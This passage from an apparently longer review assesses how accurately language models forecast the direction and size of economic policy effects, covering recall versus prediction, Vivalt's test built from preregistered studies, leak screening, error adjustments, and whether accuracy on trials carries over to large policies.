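It is unclear why the labels favour the pro-intervention side. That side may be right more often about the effects economists study, in which case the models have learned something true. Alternatively, selective publication or flawed designs may bias the literature, in which case a model scores higher for reproducing that bias. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that selection may have shaped their labels. The dispute over researchers' politics, described earlier, gives no basis for correcting the labels. Preregistered randomised trials published regardless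 of their results would be a better check. If models still erred towards intervention on those trials, the bias would be in the models.

### Remembering a result or predicting it

When a language model gives the published direction of an effect, it may be remembering the study from papers, textbooks or news reports in its training data. Its answer is then little evidence of how well it would predict the effect of a policy nobody has evaluated. Memory can also make a model repeat mistakes in the answer key. GPT-5.2's answers matched He's key 96.3% of the time, so it is probably repeating some of the key's mistakes unless at least 96.3% of the key is correct.

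He argues that the models were not simply repeating memorised results. Memorisation should make them more accurate on famous studies, but their accuracy was unrelated to how often other researchers had cited a study (p = 0.84). For example, the models did badly on the paper on daycare fines, which is among the most cited in behavioural economics.

This argument is weak. The test included only prominent studies, and once a model has read about a result hundreds of times, more citations may add little. Forty cases are also too few to rule out a sizeable relationship. Citations do not measure agreement either, because critics cite the studies they attack, and a model may remember both sides of a long dispute. Finally, a model that recited the daycare result without noticing that the question was reversed would have failed because it remembered the result.

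Lee and colleagues tested for recall in three ways. First, they asked the models to name the paper behind each of 68 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right title, journal and at least one author for 78%, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for 59%. The average was 23% for proprietary models and under 1% for open-weight ones. Within each model, naming the paper was not reliably linked to getting the direction right. This doesn't rule out recall, because with 68 questions a correlation has to exceed about 0.24 to be statistically significant, and a model can have learned a finding without being able to name its source. The two models that identified the most papers were also the most accurate in the basic test. That could be because recall helps, or because stronger models are better at both tasks.

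They then related accuracy to citations across 1,804 questions and again found no significant link, but the estimate is imprecise. For a question that models get right 68% of the time, it is consistent with a thousand more citations lowering accuracy to about 58% or raising it to about 85%.

Finally, they wrote 101 questions about working papers issued after August 2025, which the models were less likely to have seen. Average accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 74.7% on the original 415 pairs. This is the best evidence that the models do more than recall published results, since recall alone should have failed on new papers. The evidence is limited because the new questions cover a different mix of studies and each came with the result of a related study. Copying that result was enough to score 70% on the original pairs, so a model could have done fairly well on the new papers without predicting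 anything. A cleaner test would use only results released after a model's training ended, as the next section describes, and would give the model no related result to copy.

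## AI predictions of the size of effects not yet published

In the November 2026 study whose scoring methods were described earlier, Vivalt tested whether language models can predict the size of an effect. The test used unreleased results, which could not have been in the models' training data.

### How Vivalt built and scored the test

Economists often register a study before they see its results. The registration describes the intervention, the participants and the outcomes, and some researchers add a detailed analysis plan. Vivalt turned these documents into a test in five steps:

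1. Find registered studies whose results first became public in 2026. This gave 39 papers.
2. Have Claude Opus 5 write numerical questions from the registrations and GPT-6 Astra review them, without giving either model the results. This gave 14,103 questions.
3. Match the questions to results in the papers. Only 5,307 had a match, and 1,459 questions from 36 papers passed the later checks on units and on how closely the question fitted the result.
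4. Give each tested model the registration and ask for a forecast, without web access, using only papers released after the model's knowledge cutoff.
5. Convert forecasts and results to standard deviations, average the squared errors within each paper, and give every paper equal weight.

Astra's cutoff was 30 April 2026, so its test covers 862 questions from the 21 papers released from May onwards. Its median error was 0.053 SD, which is 2.7 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that half of people experience. The average error was 0.098 SD, almost twice the median, because its errors on a few papers were large.

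| Forecaster, papers from May 2026 onwards | Squared error, all 862 questions | Squared error, 538 questions with standard errors | The same 538, minus sampling variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0236 | 0.0145 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0239 | 0.0148 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0240 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0253 | 0.0162 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0251 | 0.0160 |
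| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0336 | 0.0245 |
| Mean effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0414 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0474 | 0.0383 |

Astra's squared error was 53% of the squared error from always predicting zero, or 38% after subtracting sampling variance. GPT-5.1 clearly performed worse than the other models, which were too close to rank with only 21 papers.

Neither benchmark is hard to beat, because neither uses information about the intervention. Vivalt therefore added a tougher one, based on an older collection of development studies. It covers 47 combinations of an intervention and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, and predicts each study's result from a meta-analysis of the others. Its squared error was 0.095, more than four times Astra's. But the effects in those studies were also larger, and after Vivalt rescaled them to the same typical size,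 the error fell to 0.035. The difference from Astra's 0.021 was then no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). The comparison suggests but doesn't establish that models do better than averaging past studies of the same intervention.

The models only slightly exaggerated the effects. In a regression of results on forecasts, Astra's slope was 0.86, so a forecast 0.10 SD higher went with a result about 0.086 SD higher. The 80% ranges were also about right for five of the six models, containing between 75% and 83% of the reported effects, but GPT-5.1's contained only 65%. Errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider, so readers can use the width to judge which forecasts to trust less. However, the ranges are for the reported estimate, so one may be wide only because the model predicted a small study.

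### Screening for leaked results

A paper's results can become public before its release, because researchers give talks, post slides and speak to journalists. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in companion papers, seminar and conference abstracts, authors' CVs and the media, and dropped a paper if any of its findings had appeared before the test period. One paper was dropped because an author had described a finding in the press, although the author may have been talking about a different study. The models were also asked to report any results they recalled. They reported none from the 39 papers but some from papers Vivalt had already excluded, which suggests that asking detects recall at least some of the time.

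Vivalt also removed each model's best-forecast papers one by one, up to about half the sample. If leaks explained the models' success, this should have eliminated their advantage, but every model still beat the mean of the remaining papers. The check is demanding because it removes genuine successes as well as any leaks.

Pilot results in the registrations could also have helped the models. Three of the 21 papers in Astra's sample had plans that included pilot findings, and those papers supplied 611 of the 862 questions. The plan for one of them, an audit of racial discrimination by nursing homes, reported pilot gaps of 11 to 20 percentage points. Without the three papers, Astra's squared error rises from 0.021 to 0.023, but the error from always predicting zero also rises, from 0.040 to 0.044. The models' advantage therefore doesn't depend on pilot results, which a government would often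 have anyway.

Some researchers also updated their registrations late. The analysis plan for a trial of an AI tutor, dated 13 May 2026, contained figures on pupils' actual use of the platform. Vivalt removed these figures before asking for forecasts. She found no main results in the supplied documents, but acknowledges that researchers who already knew their results could have revised a plan in ways that hinted at them.

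Screening by release date also can't remove any bias that a model has learned from earlier studies, though this matters less when the new studies are randomised trials.

### The two studies without randomisation

Only two of the 39 candidate papers did not use randomisation. Both used difference-in-differences, as many evaluations of laws do. One is the study of locked phone pouches in schools, and the other is *The Effects of SNAP Sugary Drink Restrictions on Consumption and Welfare* (Allcott, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2026). SNAP helps poor American households buy food, and in 2026 some states stopped recipients from spending the benefits on sugary drinks.

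| | Phone pouches | Sugary drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the full sample of 1,459 | 35 | 14 |
| Questions in Astra's sample of 862 | 0 | 14 |
| Share of the weight in the full sample | 1 paper in 36 | 1 paper in 36 |
| Share of the weight in Astra's sample | none | 1 paper in 21 |

Astra's headline score includes 14 questions from one paper about a policy that researchers evaluated without a lottery. Even if bias had added 0.01 to the squared error on that paper, the average over 21 papers would have risen by only about 0.0005.

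The drinks study found that in the first ten states, the average SNAP household bought 12.4% less of the excluded drinks, with a standard error of 1.0. This is a useful test case because textbook economics implies a much smaller effect. Most recipients also spend their own money on food, so they could pay for drinks in cash and use the benefits for something else. Frisvold and Lozano Rojas, in *Short-Run Impacts of SNAP Restriction Waivers on Beverage Purchases*, estimated a 13% fall in soda purchases and also concluded that the result contradicts standard theory. Two teams reached similar estimates, so "decrease" is a safe reference answer, though both estimates could be slightly off if, for example, households stocked up just before the rules changed.

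The drinks study's plan contained made-up coefficients, labelled as hypothetical, so Vivalt recalculated the scores without the study as a robustness check. Astra's squared error was 0.021 with the study and 0.022 without it, while always predicting zero gave errors of 0.040 and 0.042. Because papers count equally, the error on the drinks study alone is 21 times the score with it minus 20 times the score without it. Allowing for rounding, that is at most about 0.017 for Astra and 0.011 for always predicting zero, so we can't tell from these figures which forecast was closer for that study.

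Standardised errors can be small even when a forecast misses a study's main finding. A forecaster who followed the textbook and predicted no change would have missed the main finding of this study, but their squared error on it would have been at most 0.011, about half of Astra's average across all papers. This is because purchases differ so much between households that a 12% fall is a small fraction of a standard deviation. An error in per cent would be more informative for a government deciding whether to restrict drinks.

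Vivalt plots the error for each paper but does not compare the two designs, and two papers would be too few for a comparison. The two papers are also unusually good examples of difference-in-differences, because both teams registered their plans in advance. A random selection of published studies of state laws would probably give less reliable reference answers.

### Where subtracting the sampling variance falls short

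Vivalt reports that Astra's squared error falls from 0.021 to 0.015 after adjusting for sampling variance. This comparison understates the effect of the adjustment because the second figure covers fewer questions. On the same 538 questions, the error falls from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so sampling error accounts for 39% of Astra's unadjusted squared error.

In a randomised trial this subtraction is close to correct, because random assignment removes bias on average. Bias can still arise if many participants drop out or if papers omit outcomes with disappointing results. Nearly two thirds of the original questions had no matching result, though often for harmless reasons such as a different unit or time period.

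With the other designs, the subtraction leaves the study's bias in the score, as the earlier decomposition of errors showed. If the study's standard error also doesn't account for shocks common to a whole state, it will be too small and the examiner will subtract too little.

To see how much this could matter, suppose Astra had earned the same adjusted score, 0.0145, on studies whose biases had a spread of 0.10 SD, as in the earlier examples. Always predicting zero reproduces none of the bias, so its true squared error would be 0.0383 − 0.0100, or 0.0283. Astra's would depend on how much of the bias it had absorbed from the literature:

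| Share of the bias that the model reproduces | True squared error | Compared with always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0045 | 16% |
| Half | 0.0145 | 51% |
| All | 0.0245 | 87% |

The same score could come from an excellent forecaster or from one that barely improves on predicting zero. When forecasts are judged against trials, the adjusted score corresponds to only one level of accuracy, apart from chance variation.

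### Survey experiments and human forecasters

Ashokkumar and colleagues ran the other large test of effect sizes, published in *Nature*. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers to 70 preregistered, nationally representative survey experiments, which together contained 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as people's pooled forecasts did. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so recall does not explain it.

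However, the predicted effects were too large, by a factor of around two according to a commentary on the study by Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. Correlation doesn't reflect this error, because a forecaster that doubles every effect still has a perfect correlation of 1 with the true effects. Its squared error for a true effect t is (2t − t)² = t², the same as if it had always predicted zero. Such a forecaster could reliably choose the best of ten messages, but its predictions would need correcting before they could be used to decide whether that message is worth its cost.

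If the exaggeration is stable, halving every forecast would make this forecaster perfect. But someone has to estimate the right multiplier from earlier studies, and it may not apply to new ones. Astra's slope of 0.86 implies a multiplier of roughly 0.86 rather than 0.5. The difference could come from the newer model, from asking directly for an effect instead of simulating respondents, or from the kinds of experiments.

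Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments in one large experiment, with 606 effects in total. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects than they had for the survey experiments, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did, so the megastudies were evidently harder for the experts too. One reason may be that treatments within a megastudy often resemble one another, which leaves smaller differences to predict.

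*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on human forecasters. It analyses the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers ask people to predict the results of their studies. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, from more than 4,700 people according to the platform, and 66 of the projects had results to compare with the forecasts. On average, people also overestimated the effects, but the average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the field of the study made no difference.

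More confident people were less accurate. Vivalt's models, by contrast, made smaller errors when they gave narrower ranges, though that comparison is between questions rather than between people. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking human forecasts and giving more weight to people with a good record.

No set of human forecasts covers all 36 papers in Vivalt's AI test, so the two sets of results can't show whether models beat experts at predicting policy effects. In the survey experiments, where people and GPT-4 faced the same task, Bickley notes that their combined forecasts were more accurate than either alone. The drinks policy offers a chance for a direct comparison, because Allcott, Finkelstein and colleagues asked health, labour, public and behavioural economists to predict the result of *Impacts of SNAP Sweetened Drinks Restrictions* (2026). Their survey closed on 1 August, three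 weeks before the date on the paper.

### Household surveys as reference answers

Other tests cover responses to policy but use reference answers that are not estimates of an effect. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) contains 32 prediction tasks built from six American household surveys. In 14 of them, the model is also told about a policy or some other change, such as the 2008 stimulus payments, extended unemployment benefits or a lost job. It then predicts what a particular household did or said, and the reference answer is that household's own survey response.

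For the ten of these tasks with numerical answers, the baseline is a forecast that the household will not respond at all. Claude Fable 5.1's absolute error was 13.6% lower than the baseline's, Claude Opus 5's was 9.5% lower and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 8.7% lower. A conventional machine-learning model trained separately on each task had an error about 21% lower than the baseline's.

These scores mostly measure skill at forecasting outcomes. Suppose a household spends $12,600 in the quarter after a $900 payment and would have spent $12,300 without it, so the payment's effect is $300. A model that predicts $12,600 gets a perfect score whether it attributes none of the spending to the payment or all $900. Testing whether a model can predict the effect requires a comparison group. The 2001 tax rebates could supply one, because the government timed them by digits of people's Social Security numbers.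 The test would be whether the model predicts the gap in spending between households that were paid early and those paid late.

A few tasks use households' own answers about a hypothetical effect. In one, households reported what share of a permanent 10% rise in income they would spend or donate. The median answer was 5%, while Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra predicted 30% to 40%. Huang and colleagues count this as overprediction, which is correct for a forecast of survey answers. In standard economic theory, however, people spend most of a permanent rise in income, so the models' predictions may be closer to what households would actually do.

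The errors on unemployment are harder to excuse. Only half of the unemployed people in one task were still unemployed a month later, but the three models predicted this for 94% to 100% of them. The models didn't correctly identify anyone who stopped looking for work, either in that task or in the one about the length of unemployment benefits. A model that never predicts that people will stop looking can't predict how longer benefits change the number who do.

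One result is relevant to whether skill at ordinary forecasting extends to policy. Huang and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the tasks that did not involve a policy and averaged 16 of its predictions. It slightly beat Fable 5.1 on new numerical questions from those tasks. It also improved on the policy tasks, but its error there was still 13% higher than always predicting no response would give. A larger model given the same training got slightly worse on the policy tasks.

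### A weaker reference answer: rule changes on Weibo

In its test of rule changes on Weibo, *No Note Is an Island* compares what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without each change. That estimate projects forward the trend and weekly pattern from before the change. The questions cover four measures of activity, each over days 1–14 and days 29–90 after the change.

No other platform serves as a comparison group, so the estimated effect of the new rule includes the effects of anything else that changed on Weibo during those three months, such as a major news story that attracted false claims. Difference-in-differences would at least remove shocks that also affected the comparison group.

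The dates also cause problems. The first rule change came on 7 November 2023 and the second on 20 December, so about three quarters of the later window for the first change falls after the second, and the labels from that window reflect both rules. The archive begins only 82 days before the first change, which is little data for a 90-day projection. The third event was an update to the platform's published rules, with no confirmed date on which anything changed in practice.

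The researchers say their labels describe activity associated with the policies and do not show what caused it. They report that language models could partly predict the direction of changes in activity, but simulations guided by the models reproduced daily activity poorly. The first result shows some skill at predicting how a platform's activity moves around a rule change. It is not evidence about the rules' effects, so an examiner should not average it with scores from randomised trials.

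### Whether accuracy on trials carries over to large policies

Randomisation helps researchers estimate an effect, but it does not make the effect easier to predict. A model that can predict how much a reminder helps people take their medicine in a trial should do just as well when every clinic sends one. Vivalt's papers also cover settings as varied as tutoring in Sierra Leone, electricity use, property tax appeals and savings in Kenya, so the models' success does not come from a single familiar topic. Minimum wages and health insurance have been studied far more than most of these topics, so if more background helps, the effects of large policies could even be easier to forecast.

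Vivalt also argues that where no trial exists, a government will rely on somebody's judgement, so an AI forecast only has to be better than that judgement. This is a fair standard, but showing that AI forecasts meet it requires comparing them with human forecasts of the same large policies, which the existing tests don't do.

One reason a model's accuracy on trials may not carry over to large policies is scale. Prices, wages and competitors' behaviour hardly change in a small trial, but they may account for much of a large policy's effect. Two trials in Vivalt's sample, for example, tried to help people search for jobs. Suppose such a programme raises employment among participants by two percentage points, but half of the extra jobs would otherwise have gone to other job seekers. Offering it to everyone then raises employment by one point or less. A model that has learned from trials to predict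 two points would be accurate for the next trial but would overestimate the effect of the national programme.

The models also worked from unusually good descriptions. A registration specifies who gets what, when, and how the researchers will measure the outcome, and forecast errors tended to be smaller for studies with longer descriptions. A bill before a legislature may leave the details to agencies and local officials, whose later choices can change the effect but are not available for a forecaster to read in advance.

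Trials and large policies also differ in the earlier studies a model can draw on. Errors in previous trials mostly average out, but studies of a large policy may share a bias. For example, the published estimates of the effect of right-to-carry laws changed direction between 1997 and 2019.

How well accuracy on trials carries over to policies probably depends on how the policy works. The drinks restriction applied to millions of people, but its effect was largely the sum of separate household purchasing decisions, much like the decisions people make in trials. Accuracy on trials is reasonable, though indirect, evidence that models can forecast policies of this kind. It is much weaker evidence that they can forecast the effects of a national minimum wage or a stimulus package, which depend on how firms and workers respond to one another.

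A direct test would need many more reference answers than the two in Vivalt's sample. In the earlier example, about 11 unbiased studies with standard errors of 0.03 SD were enough to tell a perfect forecaster from one who is always 0.05 SD too high. If the studies' biases had a spread of 0.10 SD, it would take about 137, even if the forecasters' errors were unrelated to the biases. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* is an open contest with a first round in December 2026 and $500,000 in prizes for its pilot. It will add many forecasts, but only of randomised trials.

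Job training is a more promising place to start, because Chetty and colleagues have estimated how far their digital-twin estimates tend to differ from trial results. An examiner could therefore use the digital-twin estimates to score forecasts for programmes that never had a trial. The examiner could then compare a model's accuracy on small experimental programmes with its accuracy on large established ones, for the same type of policy and outcome.
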